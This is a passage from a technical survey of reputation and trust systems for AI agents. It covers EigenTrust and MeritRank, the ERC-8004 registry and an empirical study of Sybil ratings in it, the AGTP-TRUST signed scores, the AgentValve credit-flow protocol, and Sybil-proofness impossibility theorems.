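When Y votes, the system ignores the links from Y, so the three further members of Z don't count. When Y doesn't vote, the system can use neighbourhood consensus to treat its three members as voting no, because each trusts only an agent that votes no, and count them with the two members of Z that A trusts directly. So A trusts X more than Y and Y more than Z, but Z more than X.

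The theorem concerns votes on one item, so it doesn't directly cover a score for every agent. It also doesn't rule out passing trust along a chain. Andersen and colleagues replace transitivity with two other requirements. The first, which they call trust propagation, applies when A has as many links to B as B has to other agents. Replacing A's links to B with direct links to the agents B trusts must then leave every recommendation unchanged. The second is that duplicating all of an agent's links must also leave recommendations unchanged.

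Exactly one system meets these two requirements and the first four. It follows randomly chosen links from A and stops at the first agent that has voted. If this walk is more likely to end at a yes than at a no, the system recommends yes. It can treat agents symmetrically and still resist Sybil attacks because every recommendation starts from a particular agent. The symmetry in Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not allow such a starting point.

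False identities are useless against this system. If B wants A to hire C, B does best by voting yes, because the walk ends as soon as it reaches B. Personalised PageRank, which is EigenTrust's calculation with A as the only pre-trusted agent, lets the walk continue past agents that have voted. According to Andersen and colleagues, personalised PageRank meets the symmetry, positive response and transitivity requirements but not the other two, and voters can manipulate it by changing their links.

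### MeritRank's three kinds of decay

Ranking each identity separately can hide an attacker's total gain. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker with a thousand identities, each with a modest score, may get some work from other agents through every one. They therefore compare the attacker's total score across all its identities with the score it has earned by honest work.

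Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, use a similar measure. They call a system Sybil-tolerant if the ratio of the extra score to the honestly earned score stays below some limit, however many identities the attacker creates. They settle for tolerance because they think a reputation system can't have all three of these properties:

- It works for any kind of contribution.
- It doesn't depend on a trusted party.
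- It resists Sybil attacks fully.

This is a conjecture, supported by a comparison of three approaches. A trusted organisation can check identities and score any kind of work, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs need no such organisation, but they suit only work that a program can verify, such as storing a file. Ratings need no trusted organisation and can cover any work, but Sybil attacks can distort them.

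MeritRank starts from ratings and reduces scores in three ways. One lowers the scores of agents farther from A, because a walk from A ends at each step with probability α. Under personalised hitting time, an agent's score is the chance that a walk reaches it at least once. In the three-agent example with α at 0.2, B scores 0.73 and C scores 0.56. If C adds its extra identity, C still scores 0.56 because a second visit doesn't count. B's score falls to 0.64 because C no longer sends walks back to A, but B still ranks first.

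C could instead arrange many identities in a chain, and each would get some score. With α at 0.2, each identity has 80 per cent of the previous one's score, so their total cannot exceed four times C's own score, however long the chain. With α at 0.4, the limit is one and a half times C's score.

MeritRank also multiplies an agent's score by 1 − β if nearly all the walks that reach the agent pass through the same intermediary. In the NostrAgent example, a β of 0.5 would halve the scores of B's twenty false identities, and C's score too, because all of C's support came through B. The penalty also affects an honest newcomer whose only client so far is B, and it doesn't catch every attack. In the three-agent example, walks reach C both directly from A and through B, so a penalty that applied only when every walk used the same intermediary would reduce the extra identity's score but not C's.

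The remaining reduction depends on time, so that old ratings gradually lose weight.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested all three on data from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a digital currency and makes decisions by members' votes. The data covered June 2019 to May 2022 and contained 2,057 participants and 35,853 links between them. Participants earned reputation when, for example, others liked their posts. The researchers then simulated an attacker, chosen at random from the ten participants with the highest reputation, who created false identities every week after the first 20 weeks. The test was demanding because walks started from those same ten participants.

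Decay with distance limited the attacker's gain, and the penalty for a single connection reduced it further. The penalty also changed the scores less than decay with distance did, so Nasrulin and colleagues prefer it. But they measured how far the scores moved from those without decay, which doesn't show whether either set of scores identified the best contributors.

Giving older ratings less weight made the attack more profitable, because the attacker could produce new ratings from false identities every week while honest participants lost credit for earlier work. Old ratings of AI agents still need some discount, since the operator may have replaced the model, but A could base the discount on the software measurements in signed receipts instead of on age.

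### One score for every job and every client

Mittal suggests that AI agents use EigenTrust to share reputation on top of A2A and MCP. The ratings could come from signed receipts or from a public registry such as ERC-8004. But contract work differs from file sharing in ways that affect how well a single score works.

Nearly every user of a file-sharing network wants files that match their names and can soon tell whether they got them, so one score for each peer can serve everyone. AI agents do many kinds of work, but EigenTrust as published doesn't distinguish between types of job. If agent B earns a high score by translating, its ratings of contract summarisers also count for more. An operator could run a separate calculation for each skill, but each would have fewer ratings to use.

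Clients also have different standards, as A and B do about annexes. Averaging over many clients doesn't correct this if most of them share B's standard, because the final score reflects only what the typical client wants.

A also can't tell from the score whether C is good enough to hire. All the scores add up to 1, so C's 0.31 is its share of the total, not a 31 per cent chance of success. If many more agents joined and earned ratings, C's score would fall even if its work stayed the same. Kroehl's shopping agent may deal only with partners that score at least 60, but a fixed threshold like that wouldn't work with raw EigenTrust scores. A can use the scores to choose between B and C, but needs other evidence to decide whether to hire either.

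Somebody also has to choose the pre-trusted agents. Kamvar and colleagues advise choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and warn against including any member of a malicious group. In a market for agents, the company that runs the market would probably choose them, and it might prefer its own agents or those of large customers. A could avoid relying on the company's choice by running the calculation itself with its own trusted contacts as the pre-trusted agents, but its scores would then differ from everyone else's.

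Kamvar and colleagues offer a simpler compromise, in which A mixes the global score with its own share for each agent. After C's attack, the global scores were 0.17 for B and 0.31 for C, and A's own shares were 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. If A weights them equally, B gets 0.49 and C gets 0.26, so B is ahead again. This helps only with agents that A has already used. If A had never worked with C, its own share for C would be zero, the same as for an agent that had failed every job.

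## ERC-8004: a public reputation registry and what was found in it

To run EigenTrust or MeritRank, A needs other agents' ratings. ERC-8004 is a standard for publishing ratings permanently on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where anyone can read them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in *ERC-8004* (August 2025) as an addition to A2A, which they thought assumed that agents already trusted each other. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

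The standard defines three registries. Each is a smart contract, which is a program that a blockchain stores and runs.

- The identity registry lists agents and links each one to a description.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the job or by hardware attestation.

### From registration to a rating

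Suppose that C's operator registers Clause Reader and A later hires it.

1. The operator calls the identity registry, which creates a token with the next free number, say 8412. It is a non-fungible token, the kind people use to trade digital art, so the operator can sell it.
2. The operator links the token to a registration file with C's name, a description and the addresses where C accepts A2A or MCP messages.
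3. A finds the entry, fetches C's agent card and reads the ratings for number 8412.
4. A sends C the contract through A2A. It can pay through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request, usually in the digital dollar USDC. The job and the payment both bypass the registries.
5. A sends the reputation registry a rating. This is a number with up to two tags for what it measures, and optionally a link to a file with details such as the task and proof of payment.
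6. A can revoke the rating later, but the record stays visible with a mark. Anybody can attach a response, so C's operator could show that it gave A a refund.

C could also ask for a check through the validation registry, but so far only on test networks. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed that registry as not yet deployed on the main networks.

The ratings belong to the token, so number 8412 keeps its history even if C's operator replaces the model or sells the token. The reference code, *trustless agents erc ri*, clears the payment address after a sale but leaves the ratings in place, so a buyer could acquire 200 good ratings without doing any of the work.

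### What changed before deployment

The rating rules changed twice. The table's middle column follows the later draft on Ethereum's standards site. The last column follows *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied the deployed contracts.

| | First draft | Later draft | Deployed contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rate C | Registered agents that C has authorised | Anybody that C has authorised | Anybody except C's owner and operators |
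| Where the rating is | A file linked from the client's agent card | The blockchain | The blockchain |
| Scale | A whole number | 0 to 100 | Any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative |

Under both drafts, C authorised its client when it accepted the job. This kept strangers from rating C, but C could refuse to authorise a client it expected to be critical, and its operator could authorise false clients. Honest clients and rivals can now both rate C without its permission. Unlike NostrAgent, ERC-8004 now accepts negative ratings of almost any size.

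The later draft already said that authorisation "only partially mitigates spam". The current text, as quoted by RNWY (a website that registers people and AI agents), warns that "Sybil attacks are possible, inflating the reputation of fake agents".

### Who registered

Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the start of each deployment to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records.

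| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Xiong and colleagues describe the services in the third row as live, but they checked only that they could fetch the file and that it listed a service. Many listed services may not work. In a test on 30 November 2026, included in the live counts on ASPERN's *rating changes* page, 279 of 2,088 agent hosts answered successfully. By then the registries on all compatible blockchains had about 2.36 million registrations.

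An empty registration can be honest, since somebody may reserve a number before an agent is ready. Some platforms also register agents for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Other registrations look mass-produced. The description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation" appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC.

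A rating doesn't show that an agent exists either. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client couldn't learn from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet if A is to rely on it while others try to manipulate it:

- Commensurability: all the ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
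- Robustness: a few dishonest ratings can't move the score wherever an attacker wants.
- Groundedness: each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Economic soundness: manipulating the score costs more than it earns.

They apply these to the average of all an agent's ratings and find that it meets none of them. The standard advises against using this average, and its summary function requires a list of raters to include. A can also restrict the average to one tag. These filters help with some of the problems below, but only if A knows which raters to include.

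Scores in the registry are not commensurable because the contract accepts any number under any tag. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests converting stars to a scale of 100, and recording uptime as a percentage and response time in milliseconds. Suppose one client gives C four stars, which becomes 80, another records an uptime of 99.77 per cent, and a third records a response time of 560 milliseconds. The average of these scores is about 247, and it would rise if C responded more slowly.

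Restricting the average to one tag doesn't always help. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but about a quarter were 86 or higher, so some raters apparently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. Raters can also choose the wrong tag. Quicknode displays a rating from May 2026 with the tag "revenues" and the value 86, but the rating's file describes a review of the agent's registration and card.

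The average isn't robust because it has almost no limit on the size of a rating. If C has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

changes the average to any target τ. Suppose C has three honest ratings that average 60, and its operator wants 95. One rating of 4 × 95 − 3 × 60 = 200 is enough. A rival can use the same formula to ruin an agent. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

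If the contract limited ratings to between 0 and 100, the operator would need several ratings of 100. The number is

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ),

rounded up, which is 3 × 35 / 5 = 21 in this example. Most agents have so few ratings that the attack is easier. Among ratings that seemed to use a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

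Hardly any ratings come with evidence that the agent did a job. The share of feedback with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task was 98.7 per cent on Ethereum, 100 per cent on BSC and 99.3 per cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether raters on Base had ever sent anyone USDC in the way that x402 requires. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. The other raters may still have used the agents they rated, since an agent may work for free or accept other kinds of payment, but A can't distinguish their ratings from invented ones.

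The attacks are also cheap. The median fee for one feedback record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. One record was enough to push the median agent's score past 90, so these fees are also the median cost of doing that. Xiong and colleagues compare the Base fee with the median payment received by agents on Base, which was $0.70, or 259 times the fee. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it leaves out agents with no traceable payments and because an agent's past income isn't what an attacker would gain. Still, the fee is so low that a single contract job would pay for thousands of false ratings.

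### Raters with a common source of money

The rule against rating one's own agent covers only the addresses of the owner and operators. C's operator can therefore open a new wallet and rate C from it. The wallet needs the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee, and the ledger shows who sent it.

Xiong and colleagues use this to find related raters. For each rater's wallet, they look up the wallet that first sent it money, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on. Suppose wallet 1 first funded wallets 2 and 3, and wallet 3 first funded wallet 4. If wallets 2 and 4 have both rated agents, the method groups them because both can be traced back to wallet 1. It also connects groups on different blockchains if the same address funded them.

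| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with some flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

If A ignored all flagged feedback, 3,770 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base would still have a rating, as would 954 of 4,310 on BSC and 1,312 of 1,559 on Ethereum.

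The method could also flag honest raters. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges. Tracing the money back several steps increases this risk because two strangers' wallets may lead to the same exchange. A platform that pays its users' first fees would also make them look coordinated.

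A company might also run an automatic service that tests agents and posts the results from several wallets. Even if the service is honest, its ratings are one source's opinion, so A should count them once. Exchange customers, however, each have their own experience, so discarding their ratings loses evidence.

False positives could change the findings more on Ethereum than on BSC. On BSC, one group of 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. They rated 312 agents repeatedly, and 73 per cent of their ratings were exactly 70. Even if every other flagged rater on BSC were an innocent exchange customer, most of the feedback would still come from this group. The evidence is weaker for Ethereum, where Xiong and colleagues' example is a group of nine wallets that gave 90 ratings to three agents, only 3 per cent of the total.

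The method also misses some coordinated raters. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the wallets made any further transactions. The main method didn't link the wallets because it doesn't count a smart contract as a common funding source. Xiong and colleagues found the connection by tracing who had operated the contract.

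The coordinated raters' aims are less clear. On Ethereum, among agents that also had other feedback, flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points. The increase was about 16 points for agents with a valid file and a listed service, the ones clients are most likely to hire. But on BSC, flagged ratings lowered the median score by 9 points, and on Base they hardly changed it. Many of the agents rated on Base had no service to sell, so their raters were probably not trying to win them work.

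### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes, two of which concern what the registries record. One is a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that catalogues can hide placeholders. The other is a list of permitted tags, each with a unit and a range that the contract enforces, with a single tag for overall quality. The tag rules would prevent absurd averages and individual ratings such as −155,000, but not false ratings within the permitted range.

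They also want the registry to offer a safer way to combine ratings. It would use a median or an average that leaves out extreme ratings, limit how much each rater can contribute, and give more weight to agents with several raters who can prove they interacted with them. The limit is necessary because one rater on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

A median resists a single extreme rating but not a majority of false ones, and most agents have so few ratings that a false majority is easy to create. In the example with three honest ratings, four false ratings of 100 raise the median to 100, which costs about one cent in fees on Base. The average limited to 100 needed 21 false ratings to reach 95. Later data suggest that even three honest ratings would be unusual. According to ASPERN, 217,859 of 236,802 rated agents (92 per cent) have exactly one rater, and ten addresses wrote 34 per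 cent of all 911,582 ratings.

Another recommendation is that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Proof of payment is currently just an entry in a file that the contract doesn't check, and its presence doesn't indicate a more reliable rating. On Base, 92.6 per cent of ratings with this proof came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues want the protocol to confirm that the rater paid the rated agent's own wallet before rating it.

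It is hard to confirm that a particular agent was paid. Of 669 payment references traced on Base, 668 led to a single account that holds money for many jobs and pays agents later, at addresses other than the ones in their registrations. Even a confirmed payment may not show that an agent had an independent customer. Its operator could hire it from a second wallet for $100, receive the $100 in the agent's wallet and lose only the fees.

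To make this expensive, Xiong and colleagues suggest that raters put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating, or that ratings count in proportion to the money paid. A deposit would need a judge who can tell whether C's summary was bad, and it might discourage honest clients, who gain little from rating C. Weighting by payment favours large customers, and an operator can still pay itself unless each payment carries a substantial charge.

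The final recommendation is a default filter that groups raters by shared funding or verified identity, limits each group's influence and extends the ban on self-rating to the owner's whole group. The filter would have the same false positives as the study, and attackers who knew the rule could avoid it, for example by first funding each wallet from a different exchange. *AgentValve* (2026), a payment protocol designed in response to such problems, limits the credit that false identities can get instead of trying to detect them.

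### Leaving the score to other services

The standard's later draft presents public signals in a common format as the protocol's contribution, and deliberately leaves it to other services to calculate reputations and judge the raters. On this view, the findings show what happens when somebody uses the raw average, which the standard warns against.

The division makes sense because clients have different standards, and if the contract fixed one formula, every attacker would know exactly what to target. It also lets services compete to find better methods. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score for agents on Base.

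Xiong and colleagues answer that the reputation system for raters doesn't yet exist, and that any service would have to use the same records. A service can discard ratings that look false, but it can't supply proof of a job if the rater gave none, or determine what scale the rater had in mind. The results are therefore evidence of problems with the data as well as with the average.

A could use the registry more safely by starting from raters it already trusts, as EigenTrust does with pre-trusted peers, but the ratings are too sparse for this. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, studied Ethereum's registries up to 9 June 2026. About 95 per cent of agents had no client ratings, and agents rarely rated other agents. Most ratings came from ordinary wallets, whose owners could be people or unregistered agents. A path of ratings from A through B to C would therefore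 seldom exist. OB-David accepts that much of the agents' work happens off the blockchain and that high fees discourage ratings on Ethereum, so agents may interact more than the records show.

Combining an agent's ratings from several blockchains might help. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities on different blockchains and keeping penalties on its record even if the agent later removes a link. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base and found no correlation between the two scores. They advise making each blockchain's ratings reliable first, because a shared score would otherwise spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the others.

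### Additions to the standard

Independent checks would help A more than better averages, but the validation registry is the least finished part of ERC-8004. According to Quicknode, developers were still working out in April how the registry should handle attestation from trusted hardware. Xiong and colleagues report no deployment of it on the main networks of the three blockchains.

Other standards partly fill the gap. One of them, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), is final and defines how outside providers can check a registered agent's token, website, smart-contract code and wallet. These checks might show A that C's website is insecure, but not that C's summaries leave out clauses.

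*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract that holds the client's payment until an evaluator marks the job as complete. The evaluator can attach a reason, and the result can feed into a reputation system such as ERC-8004. This would connect ratings to funded jobs and give A an opinion besides the client's. A would still have to trust the evaluator, and C's operator could stage a job if it controlled both the client and the evaluator.

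Scores could also come from payment histories. Researchers at Circle, the company that issues USDC, tested rankings of service providers based on these histories. Cryptured's *Circle Anduin Research Tests Payment-Based Reputation* (2026) points out that the experiment measured later purchases, not quality or safety.

### A score signed by one authority

An alternative is to make a named authority responsible for the score. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes a system in which this authority, called the issuer, calculates and signs an agent's trust score. The specification, known as AGTP-TRUST, is a June 2026 Internet-Draft and part of AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents.

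The score is a number from 0 to 1, issued with the time it was calculated. A can check the issuer's signature, see how old the score is and decide whether to ask for a new one. The issuer may also break the score into parts, such as past behaviour and the opinions of other agents. Hood keeps the score separate from three tiers that describe how well the agent's identity has been established, so an agent can have a high score for its behaviour even if nobody has verified its company affiliation.

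Hood compares issuers to credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax, and invites these companies to rate agents too. Bureaus share a way of identifying people and exchanging scores, but keep their formulas secret. AGTP-TRUST likewise lets each issuer set its own formula and treats that formula as the issuer's intellectual property. Several issuers may rate the same agent, and A chooses which to believe.

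This is almost the reverse of ERC-8004, which publishes the ratings but no definitive score. Unlike the public contract, an issuer can check that raters are real companies, ask for invoices and discard ratings from C's own wallets, so false identities are useless against a careful issuer. But A can't recalculate the score or find out what the issuer left out, and it has to trust the issuer not to favour operators who pay for ratings. Scores from different issuers also may not be comparable, since one issuer's 0.8 may be another's 0.6.

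Lenders eventually find out whether people repaid their debts, so they can measure how good a credit bureau's scores are without knowing the formula. But mistakes in contract summaries may stay hidden, so A would need an issuer that has lawyers check a sample of C's work, and AGTP-TRUST doesn't require this. Hood describes the document as an early draft, with the list of score components and the guidance on calculation still to be worked out.

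## AgentValve: trust as a limited amount of credit

Whoever calculates C's score, A still has to decide how much money to risk on C. Some protocols instead treat A's trust in B as the amount A is willing to lose if B cheats. In *Trust Is Risk* (Thyfronitis Litos and Zindros, 2017), users keep bitcoins in accounts they share with people they trust, and either party can spend the money. If A leaves $50 in an account it shares with B, A trusts B with $50.

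AgentValve, the October 2026 payment protocol that responds to the false ratings in ERC-8004's registries, uses credit limits instead of deposits.

### The largest flow from A to C

Suppose A is willing to lose $30 to B and $15 to a fourth agent, D. B is willing to lose $20 to C, and D is willing to lose $25 to C. Each limit is the capacity of a link. Links run one way, so A can extend credit to B even if B extends none to A.

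A has no direct link to C, but credit can reach C through B and D. B's link to C has a capacity of $20, so at most $20 can pass through B. A extends D only $15, so at most $15 can pass through D. The maximum flow from A to C is therefore $35.

A cut is a set of links that includes at least one from every path from A to C. B's link to C and A's link to D form a cut with a total capacity of $35. No flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, and by a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest cut capacity.

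The twenty false identities that B created in the NostrAgent example would make no difference here. If all of C's support comes through B, A's link to B is a cut, so C can receive at most $30 whether B supports it directly or through twenty identities. Two honest advisers who share a link both still count, but together they can pass on only as much as that link allows. Every flow also starts from a particular agent, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem about symmetric scores doesn't apply.

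In *AgentValve*'s example, two links run from honest agents to an attacker, each with a capacity of 10. The attacker has created four more identities, which extend 1,000 in credit to each other. The two links form a cut between the honest agents and the attacker, so at most 20 can flow across, however much credit the attacker's identities extend to each other.

This limit applies to the attacker's identities combined only if the software tracks credit already in use. If it checked the five identities separately, it could find a flow of 20 to each and allow a total loss of 100.

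### Advogato and Bazaar

Raph Levien dealt with this problem on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified each other, and the site used these certificates to decide who could post articles. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004), an unfinished thesis, describes the method. Flow enters the network at a few trusted accounts, called the seed. Every account has a capacity that depends on its distance from the seed. An account that receives flow keeps one unit, which makes it a member, and can pass on the rest. The software calculates the flow to all accounts at once, so the accounts compete for it.

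If a careless member with a capacity of 3 certifies a spammer who has a thousand accounts, the member keeps one unit and passes on at most two, so at most two of those accounts can get in through that member. Levien reports that Advogato had more than 1,000 active accounts and very little spam after about 18 months, and considers this strong anecdotal evidence for the method. There was no similar site without the method for comparison, so the low level of spam could also be because spammers weren't interested.

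Advogato limited the number of false accounts. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) used maximum flow to limit the money that such accounts could steal in an online marketplace. The paper cites the case of an eBay user who created 260 accounts, faked positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

When two people complete a sale in Bazaar, they get a link worth the sale price. Before each new sale, the marketplace checks whether the maximum flow between buyer and seller covers the price, and flags the sale if it doesn't. If the sale goes ahead, the marketplace puts that much credit on hold until the buyer gives feedback. A seller therefore can't use the same credit for dozens of sales before the first complaint arrives.

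Post and colleagues tested this on 90 days of data from eBay's British site, with 8.9 million items of feedback. They calculated that Bazaar would have flagged sales worth about £165,000, or 36 per cent of those that ended in negative feedback. Some of that negative feedback may have come from buyers who were disappointed rather than cheated.

Links in Bazaar run both ways, so a fraudster can build up credit as a seller by buying goods honestly. AgentValve's one-way links prevent this, because a client extends credit to an agent only after paying it and rating the work positively. (Maximum flow is also one of the options in IETF's *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft that applies it to jobs for which both parties have signed.)

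### A payment through AgentValve

A wants to pay C $8 for a contract summary but has no direct link to C. A extends $20 of credit to B, and B extends $10 of credit to C.

1. A asks a pathfinder for a route to C. This is a program that keeps a copy of the public network of links and searches it for paths with enough credit. Anybody can run one. A large payment can be split across several paths, but the protocol limits their number and length.
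2. A sends the route to AgentValve's smart contract, which checks that every link has enough unreserved credit. If the pathfinder made a mistake or used old data, the contract refuses the payment.
3. If the route passes, the contract reserves $8 on both links and transfers $8 from A to C. It does both in one step, so no other payment can claim the same credit in between.
4. A receives the summary and rates it as positive, neutral or negative.
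5. The contract releases the reserved credit or deletes it, depending on the rating.

The table shows the credit available on each link.

| | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $20 | $10 | – |
| Awaiting feedback | $12 | $2 | – |
| After a positive rating | $20 | $10 | $8 |
| After a neutral rating, or none by the deadline | $20 | $10 | – |
| After a negative rating | $12 | $2 | – |

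After a positive rating, A has its own link to C and can make another payment of up to $8 without B's help.

C receives the $8 at step 3 and keeps it even if A rates the work negatively. Deleting the reserved credit reduces what C can receive in future but doesn't refund A. A negative rating also reduces B's credit with A by $8, although B may have done nothing except rate C's earlier work honestly.

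Like NostrAgent and EigenTrust, AgentValve treats A's satisfaction with B's work as a reason to rely on B's opinion of others. But if that opinion is wrong, A can't lose more through B than the credit it has extended to B.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

The AgentValve paper proves a limit on exposure, which is the total value of payments that honest agents could lose to an attacker at a given moment. It is at most

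Σ (available credit + reserved credit),

where the sum covers every link from an honest agent to one of the attacker's. Reserved credit counts because payments that are still awaiting feedback may turn out badly. In the example with two links of 10, the limit is 20 for any number of false identities.

The proof assumes that the blockchain works correctly and that the trust roots are honest. Trust roots are agents that supply the network's first credit. They also let new clients, who have no links yet, make their first payment using credit that a root extends to the seller. An attacker who controlled a root could direct such payments to its own sellers without the payments crossing any link that an honest agent had limited.

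Honest clients must also give accurate feedback before the deadline. If A misses it, the contract restores the credit even if C cheated. Suppose the deadline is one week and clients don't notice the fraud in time. An attacker with $20 of credit could then take $20 every week, or more than $1,000 a year, without exceeding the limit at any one time. The designers acknowledge that the limit doesn't cap total losses over time.

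This assumption fits contract summaries badly, because A will probably rate a summary positively if its fault is hidden, and so increase C's credit. C could also do honest work until it has $500 of credit, then take $500 and disappear.

The second guarantee concerns clients who attack the network by giving unfair ratings. A negative rating deletes credit along the whole path, so a malicious client could try to destroy the links between honest agents. AgentValve makes the client pay for this. To send a payment through honest agents, the attacker first needs a link into their part of the network, and it gets one only by paying an honest agent and rating the work positively. If paths can have at most L links, then

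credit destroyed between honest agents ≤ (L − 1) × total paid by the attacker to honest agents.

With L = 4, the attacker hires an honest agent for $10 and rates the work positively, which creates a $10 link to that agent. It then sends $10 to one of its own identities. The payment's path enters the honest network through the new link, crosses two links between honest agents and leaves. The attacker rates this payment negatively, and the contract deletes $10 from every link on the path. Honest agents have lost $20 of credit with each other, and the attacker must buy another link before it can repeat the attack.

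The formula allows $30 of damage in this case, but the paper's closing discussion shows that the attacker can do at most $20. The attack may cost less than $10, because the attacker also received a service, and a refund from an honest agent doesn't cancel the link.

### What the tests measured

The designers built a working version and tested it on a local copy of the Ethereum software. For realistic data, they collected 491,079 transactions made by owners of ERC-8004 agents between 29 January and 2 August 2026. They kept the 12,527 payments from one agent owner to another and used them to build a network of 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. They set each link's capacity to the total that one owner had paid the other, treating every payment as if it had earned a positive rating. They also generated networks of up to 8,192 agents, each with six outgoing links.

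AgentValve tested the exposure limit by marking five parts of the Ethereum network as hostile and adding up to 10,000 false identities to each. Possible losses under AgentValve did not change. Under two simpler rules, based on the number of positive ratings and the reported value of past business, 10,000 identities could receive 10,000 times as much as one. AgentValve's result follows from the theorem, so the test mainly confirms that no programming error breaks the limit.

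The damage from unfair ratings depended on path length. In the Ethereum network, an attacker destroyed on average 0.5 times what it had paid when paths could have two links, and 3.6 times when they could have eight. At sixteen links the figure fell to 3.1, because longer paths were more likely to include a link with little credit, which limited the whole payment.

A payment over one direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. In the Ethereum data, 87 per cent of payments went to somebody the sender had paid before, so direct links could be common. A payment to a stranger usually needs a longer path. At the same prices, a path of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56, and feedback adds $0.01 to $0.08. These fees are acceptable for an $8 summary but too high for a job worth a few cents.

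### The cost of passing trust along

*Sybilproof transitive trust protocols* (Resnick and Sami, 2009) models credit between agents more generally. Each party keeps a trust account for every other party. If A's balance for C covers what A could lose in a bad deal, A can deal with C directly. If it doesn't, a chain of accounts can support the deal. Resnick and Sami show that "some friction is unavoidable" when trust is indirect.

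AgentValve's rules illustrate how friction can arise. If A pays C through B and the work is good, the network gains one link, from A to C. If the work is bad, the network loses credit on two links. On a path of n links, a success adds the price once and a failure removes it n times. If C succeeds with probability p, total credit grows on average only if

p > n / (n + 1).

| Links in the path | Success rate needed for credit to grow |
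|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 89% |

Suppose C succeeds 75 per cent of the time, a good summary is worth $20 to A and the price is $8. Hiring C is worthwhile, since A can expect $15 of value for $8. But if A pays over four links, such jobs use up the network's credit faster than they create it.

The contract could avoid this by also increasing B's credit to C after a success. But an attacker who controlled both A and C could then stage successful jobs to increase the amount it could steal from B.

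Seuken and Parkes (2014) point out in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* that the relying party in Resnick and Sami's model sees whether each deal turned out well, so it can identify a cheat immediately. Seuken and Parkes cover a harder case, in which agents do work for each other, such as sharing files, and report it to a central service. Outsiders can't observe the work, nobody can tie a report to a real job, and agents start with no trust in each other. The service calculates scores from the reports, and each agent does its next unit of work for the requester with the highest score.

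Seuken and Parkes distinguish two degrees of transitive trust. It is strong if B can do a fixed amount of work for A and then get A to help any number of newcomers, just by reporting truthfully that each has worked for B. It is weak if B can be sure of doing this for only one newcomer. Their impossibility theorems apply to scoring systems that meet three conditions:

- An agent that has neither done nor received any work has no effect on other agents' scores.
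- Scores don't depend on agents' names.
- An agent can't raise its own score or lower a competitor's by making false reports.

| Transitive trust | Can the system prevent unlimited profit from false identities? | Can it prevent every gain from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No | No |
| Weak | Yes | No |

"Unlimited profit" means that the ratio of work the attacker receives to work it does can grow without limit. A "gain" can be as small as one unit of work for a false identity, as long as the attacker's own score doesn't fall.

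The impossibility arises because A can't tell a newcomer that really worked for B from an identity that B invented. Suppose B has done 10 units of work for A. B then creates three identities and reports that each has done 10 units of work for it. If A calculates the maximum flow separately for each identity, each appears to deserve 10 units of help. B can keep creating identities, and it loses nothing by making the reports.

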